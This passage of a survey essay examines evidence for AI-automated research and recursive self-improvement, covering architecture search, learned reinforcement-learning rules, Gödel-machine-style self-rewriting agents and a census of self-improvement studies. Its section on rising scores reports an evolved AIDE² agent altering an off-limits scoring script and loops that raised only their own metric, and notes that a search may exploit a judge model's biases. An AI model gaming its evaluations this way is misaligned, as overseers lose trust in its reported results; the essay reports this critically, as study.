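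In each round, the proposer took one of the ten best designs so far, read summaries of four others and three notes from a knowledge base, and rewrote the layer's code. Automatic checks rejected near-duplicates and faulty code before training. The main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are now old, so a current proposer might do better.

The selection score gave equal weight to three terms:

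score = ⅓ [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's rating]

The function σ compresses large improvements so that no single one dominates. The judge was a language model that rated complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty on a scale that put DeltaNet at 5 and its human-made successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10. After about 900 experiments, the compressed terms differed little among the best designs, so the judge had more influence on the score, and its ratings kept rising. Xu and colleagues designed the score this way to encourage more principled and diverse designs. The ratings would also rise if the search were exploiting the judge's biases.

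| Stage | Weights per model | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 reported as state of the art |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | 0.07 to 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01 percent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. This gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times that of Mamba2, the strongest human-made competitor compared, which beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Most of FusionGatedFIRNet's gain came from the eight development benchmarks, which had guided the search. It gained 1.52 points on those and 0.25 on the six held-out benchmarks. The five finalists together averaged gains of 0.77 points on the development benchmarks and 0.29 on the held-out ones.

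The title of the paper's first version, in July 2025, compared the work to AlphaGo, and skeptical readers suspected that the winners were just the luckiest of many similar designs. The benchmark scores partly support this suspicion. They have no error bars, and they put Gated DeltaNet 0.58 points below DeltaNet, although its inventors presented it as an improvement on DeltaNet. Most of that difference comes from a 6.6-point drop on one set of yes-or-no questions, so a single unstable benchmark can move the average by almost half of the headline gain.

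The loss figures are better evidence that the gains are real, because loss is an average over many tokens and so is less noisy. At 340 million weights, all 105 winners had a training loss between 0.0075 and 0.077 lower than Gated DeltaNet's. FusionGatedFIRNet's loss was 4.42 at 20 million weights and 3.40 at 340 million, compared with 4.57 and 3.51 for DeltaNet.

If we assume for illustration that the loss can't fall below 1.7, FusionGatedFIRNet removed 5.3 percent of the loss above that floor at the smaller size and 5.6 percent at the larger. With an exponent of 0.09, about what Gundlach and colleagues fitted for transformers, that is roughly equivalent to using 1.8 to 1.9 times as much compute at both sizes. The gain looks like a constant factor, with little sign of growth between the two sizes.

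On the same hardware, the finalists also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 percent more memory. Correcting for speed reduces the gain to between about 1.25 and 1.55, or between 1.0 and 1.2 with an exponent of 0.15. Better kernels might recover some of the speed. The estimate also depends on which DeltaNet run serves as the baseline. A later comparison in the same paper gives DeltaNet a loss of 4.39 at 20 million weights, lower than FusionGatedFIRNet's 4.42.

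The ranking of the small models poorly predicted the ranking of the larger ones. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark score of the 105 winners at 20 million weights, 4.09 points above Gated DeltaNet, but its lead was only 1.28 points at 340 million. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter scored highest at 340 million, 2.48 points above Gated DeltaNet, but its lead had been only 0.43 points at 20 million.

### Why 105 winners are not a new family

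The number of winners grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, while the standard for winning stayed the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But if every proposal has a 6 percent chance of beating a fixed baseline, the count will rise linearly for as long as the search runs, even if the best design never improves. In one shorter rerun, the best score did not change from the 20th result to the 100th.

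The 105 improvements can't be added together either, because they are alternative designs for the same layer. Many are also closely related, with names such as FusionGate-MS, FusionGate-MS3 and FusionGateX. The strongest ones send information along several parallel paths and learn gates that control how much each path contributes. Gates and convolutions were already standard parts, and the successful designs used them more consistently than the unsuccessful ones did.

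FusionGatedFIRNet keeps DeltaNet's memory update as one of its paths and adds a way to adjust how long the memory lasts. A new family of architectures would change something more basic, such as how the memory works or how the amount of computation grows with the length of the text. The final comparison contains no standard transformer, so the search shows an improvement within linear attention but not that linear attention has become a better choice than standard attention.

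The rules of the search favored this outcome. The instructions required the proposer to keep the layer's inputs, outputs, width and number of attention heads, and every model used the same AdamW recipe. The system also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10 percent below the baseline's. This precaution was reasonable, because an unusually low loss often means that a model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size. The largest loss reduction among the 105 winners at 20 million weights was about 6 percent.

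Xu and colleagues also supplied the search with human knowledge by condensing about 100 papers on linear attention into roughly 150 notes. A language model attributed 48.6 percent of the components in the winning designs to the papers, 44.8 percent to earlier experiments in the search and 6.6 percent to original ideas. The original share was higher, at 10.4 percent, among the designs that didn't win. A short rerun in which GPT-5.5 chose the papers did about as well, so people no longer need to select them, though the papers still contain human research.

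The findings did transfer to three related designs at 340 million weights. Rules that the system extracted from its winning designs raised the average score of Mamba2 by 0.35 points, HGRN2 by 0.14 and GLA by 2.05. GLA had started as the weakest of the three, and even its improved version, at 47.60, scored slightly below the unmodified HGRN2 and Mamba2. The transfer therefore brought the weakest design close to the other two but raised the best score only slightly.

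*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reproduced recently published methods from several areas of AI and improved 105 of them, coincidentally the same number as above, by nearly 10 percent on average, in about five hours per paper. Because these improvements apply to many different methods, they are more useful in total than 105 versions of one layer. They also fit the earlier evidence that published methods are often poorly tuned. Li and colleagues describe some of the changes as architectural, but gains of about 10 percent across many methods are still what we would expect from incremental improvement.

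Linear attention remains a popular test case. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) matches budgets by number of operations, which is fairer than matching them by tokens. According to its ethics statement, agents may overlook earlier work or raise scores without improving broader capabilities, and the study's safeguards don't guarantee novelty.

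### Search applied to data and reinforcement learning

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, extended the loop to training data and reinforcement-learning algorithms. (They also reprint the ASI-Arch scores and say that the final models trained on 100 billion tokens, but the number of steps and the batch size in the original paper come to about 16 billion.)

In the data experiment, the system wrote instructions for cleaning web text on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. It tried each set of instructions on 500 documents, then rated 50 pairs of original and cleaned text on a scale from 1 to 10. This test took very little compute because it involved no training. Cleaning with the best instructions reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion, mostly by removing leftover web code, duplicates and personal information. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights on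 500 billion tokens, which gave them a check independent of the ratings.

The average score over 18 benchmarks rose 3.96 points, from 40.17 with the original text to 44.13 with the cleaned text. DCLM, the best human-made collection in the comparison, scored 42.42, which is 1.71 points below the cleaned text.

Four tests of general knowledge, common sense and medicine account for 88 percent of the 3.96-point gain. The average gain on the other 14 benchmarks was 0.6 points. The model trained on the original text scored close to chance on all four tests. On MMLU, for example, where each question has four choices, it scored 27.49 percent, while the model trained on the cleaned text scored 46.13 percent. Small models sometimes do poorly on multiple-choice questions even when they have learned the relevant facts, so part of the jump may come from learning to answer such questions.

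This experiment still supports Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could find many improvements in training text.

For reinforcement learning, the baseline was GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the rewards, and training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. Xu and colleagues gave the system ten papers on refinements of GRPO and ran it for 300 rounds. Ten new algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, and three of them still beat it by a statistically significant margin in every tested subject on a model with 14 billion.

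The best results on competition mathematics come from short tests, where a few more correct answers can raise the score considerably. One algorithm raised the score on an AMC test from 67.5 to 80.0 percent and on AIME 2024 from 20.0 to 31.7 percent. The AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 problems, so that gain amounts to five more correct answers. On the longer MATH-500 and OlympiadBench tests, the same algorithm raised scores by 3.6 and 5.0 points.

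One of the new algorithms compares each answer with every other answer in the group instead of with the average. It passes each difference in reward through tanh, a function that compresses large values, and averages the results. This sounds like a new principle. But suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the scaling inside tanh is fixed. Every difference is then 1, 0 or −1, and tanh only multiplies it by a constant c. In a group of n answers, the advantage becomes

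c × n/(n − 1) × (reward − group average)

This is GRPO's formula without the division by the spread. In that case, the benefit must come from leaving out the division or from the algorithm's other changes, such as setting different limits on upward and downward updates and randomly omitting the most influential tokens. Such changes can be valuable, but they adjust GRPO rather than replace its basic method.

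### Where the language model's ideas run out

AgentNAS, built by Jeong and colleagues, shows how soon a language model's own designs can stop improving. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first designs complete networks for a task, up to eight at a time, and studies the results. When it makes no further progress, it divides its best design into up to 20 slots, with up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary evolutionary search then explores the resulting combinations, at most about 10¹⁸ of them. Each phase can test 160 designs.

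The complete system beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying images to predicting properties of proteins. The language model alone had already beaten the published results on 10, so most of the advantage over older methods came before the evolutionary search. The search then improved most of the designs further, but brought no improvement on two tasks. Its biggest improvement was on classifying images projected onto a sphere, where it reduced the error from 45.08 to 38.71 percent. The main results come from one run per task on small networks, so a narrow lead on any one task is weak evidence of a better design.

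When Jeong and colleagues compared the two methods on six of the tasks, the language model found strong designs quickly but leveled off early, and switching to conventional search at that point brought further gains. Since better designs remained, the plateau came at least partly from the language model, which rarely tests combinations of choices systematically. They also compared five language models. All five could design a good starting network, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to build a usable search space, which suggests that a better model could help. This is consistent with later models being better improvers, though the improver in AgentNAS doesn't change during a run.

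### A learned reinforcement-learning rule

People have usually written reinforcement-learning algorithms as equations. An agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an update rule specifies how its weights change. Most rules also train the agent to predict something useful, such as the total reward an action will eventually bring.

A learning rule can itself be learned. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used toy environments to learn a rule that also achieved non-trivial performance on Atari games. Five years later, a team at Google DeepMind published a much larger version in *Nature*. On the project's web page, *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain that their rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, which takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. Some of the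 agent's predictions have no meaning at the start, so the process that learns the rule can also discover what is worth predicting.

The training has two nested loops. In simplified form, the inner loop updates an agent's weights θ, and the outer loop updates the meta-network's weights η:

θ_new = θ − α ∇_θ L_η(θ)

η_new = η + κ ∇_η J(θ_new)

Here L_η is the loss that the meta-network defines, J measures how well the updated agent performs, and α and κ set the step sizes. Since θ_new depends on η, the second gradient measures how a small change in the rule would have changed the updated agent's performance. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first rule is useless. Many agents then learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and their combined gradients improve the rule they share.

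The search space contains every loss function the meta-network can represent. The gradient is the proposer, and the agents' performance is the test. This space is far larger than a list of existing formulas, but people still chose the basic arrangement of a policy, predictions and gradient descent.

Oh and colleagues trained a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it unchanged to train new agents in two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103. Neither rule was trained on the final test environments, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including environments with very different observations and actions. The rules also worked for agents with more weights and more data than those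 used to discover them. The agents' predictions, initially meaningless, came to identify upcoming events such as large rewards.

This is the strongest case so far for a machine-discovered learning algorithm. The tests on unseen environments resemble how people would use a new algorithm, since agents start from scratch and the rule stays fixed. The rule also performed better when the researchers added training environments, which suggests that the method had not plateaued.

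Other researchers have since tested the rule with and without one auxiliary part on Catch, a simple game played on a grid (*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, 2026). When the game stayed the same, removing that part made no difference to final performance on an 8 × 8 grid but lowered the normalized score by 0.76 on a 16 × 16 grid. After the location of the reward changed, the reduced rule learned better than the full rule on the small grid and much worse on the large one. A search that tested only on the small grid might therefore have discarded a part that was essential on the large one.

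*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams of agents. On two tasks, tuning the learning rate and the amount of exploration raised Disco103's learning-curve score by 0.001 and 0.016, both indistinguishable from zero. For MAPPO the gains were 0.062 and 0.121, although the larger one was also uncertain. A rule that works well without tuning is convenient, but a comparison at default settings can exaggerate its advantage, so there is reason to check how well earlier comparisons tuned the human-made baselines.

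The discovery took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), a much smaller follow-up, reports that the original used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Even the Atari-only rule took about 34 billion steps of experience to reach its best version. The amount of computation would matter less if many people used the rule, because a laboratory has to make the discovery only once.

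The main gap in the case for strong recursive self-improvement is that Disco103 trains agents but doesn't help discover the next rule. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the system improved a learning procedure while the improver, a procedure the researchers designed to update the meta-network, stayed fixed. Further progress came when people added 46 environments. The reported tests involve games and simulated worlds, so they don't show whether a learned rule would beat GRPO at training a large language model.

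### The results on size, scale, transfer and search space

| Result | Size | Scale | Transfer | Search space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 0.97 benchmark points; roughly 1.0 to 1.6 times the compute after correcting for speed | Advantage roughly constant between two small sizes | Small gains on held-out tests; mixed on related designs | Code for one layer; winners mainly recombine known parts |
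| ASI-Evolve, data | 1.71 points above the best human-made collection | One model size | Most of the gain comes from four tests | Instructions for cleaning text |
| ASI-Evolve, learning algorithms | 3.6 to 12.5 points for the best algorithm in mathematics | Gains held for three algorithms from 4 to 14 billion weights | Gains reported in other subjects | Changes to GRPO's formulas |
| AgentNAS | Best on 11 of 17 tasks | Small networks only | A new design for each task | Networks and blocks written by a language model |
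| Learned reinforcement-learning rule | Equal to or better than leading human-made rules | Improves with more environments; works for larger agents | Strong on unseen environments | Any loss function the meta-network can represent |

The learned rule does best on transfer and search space, and there is some evidence that it scales. It would qualify as a step change if a well-tuned rival needed several times as much experience or compute to match it, and if that advantage grew in larger runs. Primer's developers made the closest claim for language models, a fourfold reduction in training compute that increases in larger runs, but later developers adopted one of its components and kept their existing transformers.

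Using a machine-found design in a laboratory's largest training run is a demanding test of whether the design works at scale, because a failure would be very costly. Swish and squared activations have passed that test in large open models. Outsiders have little evidence about whether whole architectures and optimizers have passed it. *ArchSpace* (2026), a proposal for a public record of architecture research, points out that the experiments behind most models, including those on abandoned ideas, remain inaccessible. A laboratory could therefore already be using a machine-discovered optimizer, or could have tried a hundred and found none worth keeping, without outsiders knowing.

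## Systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure

In the searches described so far, people wrote the procedure that proposes new designs, and it stayed the same throughout. Some systems can also change that procedure, so their gains could compound.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the reward it is supposed to collect. While one part of the program works on the task, another part, the proof searcher, goes through possible proofs one after another. The machine installs a rewrite only when it has derived that

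E[future reward | rewrite now] > E[future reward | keep searching]

where E stands for the expected value. The right side includes any better rewrites that a longer search might find, so the proof also covers the decision not to wait. The new code may contain a different proof searcher, which means the machine can change its improver as freely as anything else.

A machine like this never relies on a noisy score, so it would not mistake luck for progress as the null loop does. But it would rarely find a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for working on software, that gains a new tool for running tests. The extra tool should help, but a tool built for one setup can confuse the agent in another. To prove the benefit, the machine would have to derive from its axioms how a network with billions of weights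 will use the tool on tasks it has not yet received. Zhang and colleagues consider this impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. Even if the machine found a proof, it would guarantee nothing about the real environment if the axioms described that environment wrongly.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible implementation of a fully self-rewriting system until powerful language-model agents appeared. These newer systems use testing instead of proof, which makes them practical but brings back the problem of noisy scores.

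### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then produces one new agent per iteration for 80 iterations.

Each iteration begins by selecting a parent from the archive, which holds all the working agents so far. An agent is more likely to be selected if it has a high benchmark score and few working children. Its chance never reaches zero, so the search can return to a neglected line at any time. The parent then reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature that might have helped. It receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task to carry out on its own code.

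The resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a search that always built on the best agent so far would have abandoned that lineage.

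The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set, which includes those 50. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be inflated too.

Transfer between the benchmarks is better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

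The original editing tool always handled whole files, and the agents changed it to show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model pick the best. On SWE-bench, the final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed systems. Because the starting agent was deliberately bare, much of the gain came from catching up with what engineers had already built.

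### What the controls compare

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent made every modification, so the improver never changed. Scores rose in the early iterations but soon leveled off. The second had no archive, and each new agent replaced the last as long as it could still edit code. One bad change then made all later improvements harder. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks.

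The control with the fixed improver suggests that letting the improver change was useful over the whole run. But the two runs diverged, so the comparison is not a swap test, and luck could explain part of the difference. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found no repeated runs of the full loop with audited results in the study. A single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs a lot in language model fees.

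The search changed only the harness around the language model, which for SWE-bench was always a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original and final harnesses with other models. Switching from the original harness to the final one raised the score from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini and from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were therefore not specific to one model, but their size depended on the model used.

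In principle, an agent that writes Python could write a script to train its own successor. Zhang and colleagues see this as a possibility but left it out of their experiment because training takes too much computation. The experiment therefore could not produce a new architecture or learning algorithm for the language model, and they expect the fixed model to limit how far the agents can improve.

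### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at rewriting itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, co-written by Schmidhuber, found that an agent's own score can differ from the performance of its descendants.

They therefore select by clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes their measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. A Gödel machine would prove how a rewrite would affect its whole future, whereas the scores of an agent's descendants are a sample of that future.

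Suppose agent X solves 45 percent of the tasks and its children solve 42, 40 and 38 percent. Agent Y solves 38 percent, but its children solve 44, 47 and 50 percent. Y ranks below X by its own score but above X by its descendants' scores. Y might be better at rewriting code, or its code might just be easier to improve. Descendants' scores can't separate these explanations, so they are closer to Sunehag's criterion than to a swap test. They are still enough for choosing parents, since a search can benefit from either quality.

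Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with their rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, on benchmarks that had not guided the search. They report that the harness evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel system's harness gained 10.0 points there and 13.3 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, after gaining 42.4 points on the tasks used in its search. A test run by a rival is weak evidence about the Huxley method, but it shows that selecting by descendants doesn't in itself prevent overfitting.

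### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns benchmark logs into instructions for the next change, and the agents could not edit it. The procedure was specific to coding, where the skill the benchmark measures is also the skill an agent needs to modify itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

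Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combine a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work that the benchmark measures, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent is given only the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of iterations left, and permission to change anything. The main experiments kept the language models, the method for choosing parent programs, and the tests fixed.

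In coding, making the whole improver editable brought no clear advantage. Over five runs, the new system's median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose 18.3 points, from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, compared with a gain of 16.5 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the new system made its gain without an improvement procedure designed for coding.

For the other two tasks, each system completed five runs of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes the reward function that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

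| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Human-made baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The score in paper review rose from 0 to 0.710, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. The same problem probably explains most of the zeros in the controls, since an agent choosing between two valid answers is unlikely to be wrong about every paper. The comparison with the human-made reviewer is more informative. The hyperagents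 scored 8 points higher, but the confidence interval for their score, 0.590 to 0.750, includes the reviewer's 0.630.

This problem is less severe in robot reward design. With the meta agent fixed, the system reached 0.213, well above its starting score but well below the full system's 0.372. The full system's agents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. However, the difference between the full system and the hand-adapted one was not statistically significant on either task. An editable improver thus did about as well as one that people had adapted to each task, which saves human work but doesn't show that it can do better.

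### Moving an improver to a new subject

The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* comes closer to isolating the improver. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved in the runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The meta agent could modify the task agent for 50 iterations but could not change itself. They measured the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best new one.

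Moving the whole hyperagent would not, on its own, show whether the gain came from a better improver or a better starting point. For this reason, Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who coded the versions available on 17 October 2026, did not count the experiment as a swap test. The version dated 3 November includes all four combinations of improver and starting point.

| | Starting with the original task agent | Starting with the evolved task agent |
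|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.0 | 0.100 |
| Evolved meta agent | 0.620 | 0.630 |

A single run can't fill these four cells. In the first column, both meta agents start from the same task agent and get the same number of iterations, but only the evolved one achieves much. Its confidence interval is 0.550 to 0.660, far above the other's 0 to 0.130. The experiment therefore isolates a better improver, at least for equal numbers of iterations, which may not use equal resources.

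The improver had learned a modest skill. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to features the meta agents had added to themselves, such as a log of scores across versions and a file of notes. One note records that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. Another records that a later change had overcorrected, so that the agent accepted 94 percent of papers. Keeping a record of experiments is useful in any subject, which explains why the skill transferred. An engineer could also have included this record-keeping from the start, and a system can gain from adding it only once.

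The starting score was again zero because of a format error, so part of the 0.620 came from giving valid answers. When the original meta agent could not change itself, it mostly failed to get past that error in 50 iterations. When it could change itself and had 200 iterations, the system reached 0.610 without any transfer.

A system that started with the evolved hyperagents and could keep changing them reached 0.640 after 200 iterations. This score was not statistically significantly different from 0.610, and it was barely above the 0.630 that the evolved hyperagents had reached in 50 iterations with a fixed meta agent. The inherited improver gave the system a head start, but the later rounds provided no clear evidence that gains compounded. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder near the top of the scale, so the score could plateau even if the improver were still getting better.

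The system also improved a good human-made grader, ProofAutoGrader, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. That is a useful gain, about the size we would expect from tuning.

### How 90 studies tested their claims

Evidence as good as that from the four-way transfer experiment is rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, more than 60 percent of them since the beginning of September. Of the 173 papers, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

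| What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with a method that had the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| At least two audited runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A null control, such as shuffled feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |

Twenty-six studies claim a better improver. Twenty-three of them make some related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22. Only four of the 23 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start with a matched budget. Three others use the same start but don't state that the budgets matched. Seven compare a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, and the remaining nine make other comparisons, such as with a different method.

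The census's codes may be unreliable. A language-model assistant read every paper and proposed the codes. A human then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing those codes, and the two disagreed on 177 items. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, agreed with the human on 174 of them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the corrected codes for the sample, but nobody individually checked most of the other codes.

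Only 45 percent of the RSI studies in the corrected sample tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and only 14 percent audited repeated runs. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high. The count of four in 26 is more reliable because a human coder assessed all the improver comparisons separately, but with so few studies, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 6 to 34 percent.

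A search for one phrase also misses related work under other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore coded 20 well-known studies of self-improvement, nearly all from outside the search. They found a similar pattern: 45 percent tested on unused tasks and 25 percent audited repeated runs. All these figures describe what researchers reported, so a missing test doesn't mean a system would have failed it.

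### What the four same-start comparisons found

The later improver did better in three of the four comparisons. The fourth, which gave mixed results, tested STOP, a program that improves programs and can be applied to itself. The original and self-improved versions received the same tasks and initial solutions. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

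MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original in the swap test described earlier. Tan, Sun and colleagues designed the system to change training data, the harness and the model itself, within limits on how it may train (*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, 2026). A higher-level procedure chooses the order of these changes and can rewrite how each kind is proposed. The model under improvement fills every role, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher model.

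In Sivia, the initial and learned versions of an updater revised the same skill using the same findings, and the learned version did better. In MASS, a model that had gone through one generation of improvement designed better workflows than the original. MASS is the least convincing of the positive results. One model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer, and a model that generated its practice tasks is also one of its two outside judges. The judges' scores rose, but results on two benchmarks that check answers by running code fell slightly, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

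In a similar comparison, developers had an agent discovered by AIDE² and an agent built by engineers each improve the same starting system three times. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The developers called the result inconclusive and don't claim that the discovered agent is a better improver.

These studies support the claim that a system can produce a moderately better improver under some conditions, but they don't show that the improvements compound. RSIFlow comes closest to a series of tests for compounding. Its developers applied the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial task agent. The later meta agents did better, but the developers didn't state that the budgets were equal. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not measure how many studies provide evidence of compounding.

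### Rising scores that outside tests did not confirm

In 24 of the 114 studies, including RRSI and ECG-RSI, the developers' own experiments showed a gain during development that an audit did not fully confirm. In 11 of these, the development score and the audit conflict for the same systems. In five, the gain was smaller on outside tasks or didn't carry over to a different domain, and in seven it reversed in later rounds or failed to repeat. In the remaining case, AIDE², an evolved agent altered a scoring script that was supposed to be off limits.

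Some loops improved only their own measure of progress. A-Evolve-Training, a system for training language models, used a public leaderboard as feedback. Its development score reached record highs, but the external result it was meant to improve did not move, and its developers don't present the work as evidence of recursive self-improvement. In R²Flow, most changes accepted using one kind of automatic label raised the training reward but lowered the verified score on held-out tasks.

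Other loops got worse when they ran for too long. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and a third reduced its score on finance from 66.1 to 58.3. In a benchmark built to study such loops, 78 percent of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. A laboratory can avoid this loss by keeping the earlier version, but the decline still limits how many rounds of improvement are possible with the loop.

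The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents and checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference. Its evolved proof writer beat a human-engineered one when the grading panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08. Human help can also be easy to miss in the results. In the robotics study where the robot learned to stop on the boundary of its target, people repaired the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted.

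The 24 cases are not a failure rate, because six of them concern a baseline or a discarded variant instead of the proposed system, and 64 of the 90 RSI studies don't report paired scores that could reveal a disagreement. Some selected gains also carry over to test tasks. In one controlled study, nine of 11 skills chosen on validation tasks improved performance on the test tasks.

### Where testing can replace proof

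Testing can replace proof only where tests are practical to run. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 percent rely on targets that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer. They also counted 55 loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how people verify results, from executable tests, exact answers and simulations, through reproduced results and laboratory procedures, to expert judgment without a known right answer. All but two of the loops were in fields that use executable tests, exact answers or simulations. The count more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the new loops was in a field that needs more than a simulation.

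This ranking is by kind of test and ignores the time and compute each test needs, which are large for a new architecture. The Darwin Gödel Machine could create and test 80 agents in about two weeks, two at a time, because the language model never changed. If each agent had been a new model that took a week to train, the same search would have taken 40 weeks.

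## AI-designed kernels and chips

An AI searching for faster kernels can test thousands of versions in the time it takes to train one new model, because the tests don't require training runs. The speedup depends on how much of the chip's speed engineers have left unused.

### How soon a gain reaches training

AI can raise hardware efficiency at three levels. Faster kernels get more work out of the chips a lab already has. Better data center scheduling puts idle machines to use. New chip designs raise the maximum speed kernels can reach.

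Kernels and scheduling rules are software, so engineers can start using them after testing, within days or weeks if all goes well. Chips take much longer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes chip design as often taking years, and a factory then has to make the chips.

Even a new kernel doesn't immediately improve the language model that designed it. Someone must first use the saved compute to train a successor, which can take months. In Burtsev's model, the minimum doubling time is proportional to this delay in the feedback loop. If the delay were three years, which is plausible for chips, gains that need at least 19 months to double with a half-year delay would need more than nine years.

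### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by combining language models with evolutionary search. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program and several others from a database, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
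2. A Gemini model proposes an edit to the parent.
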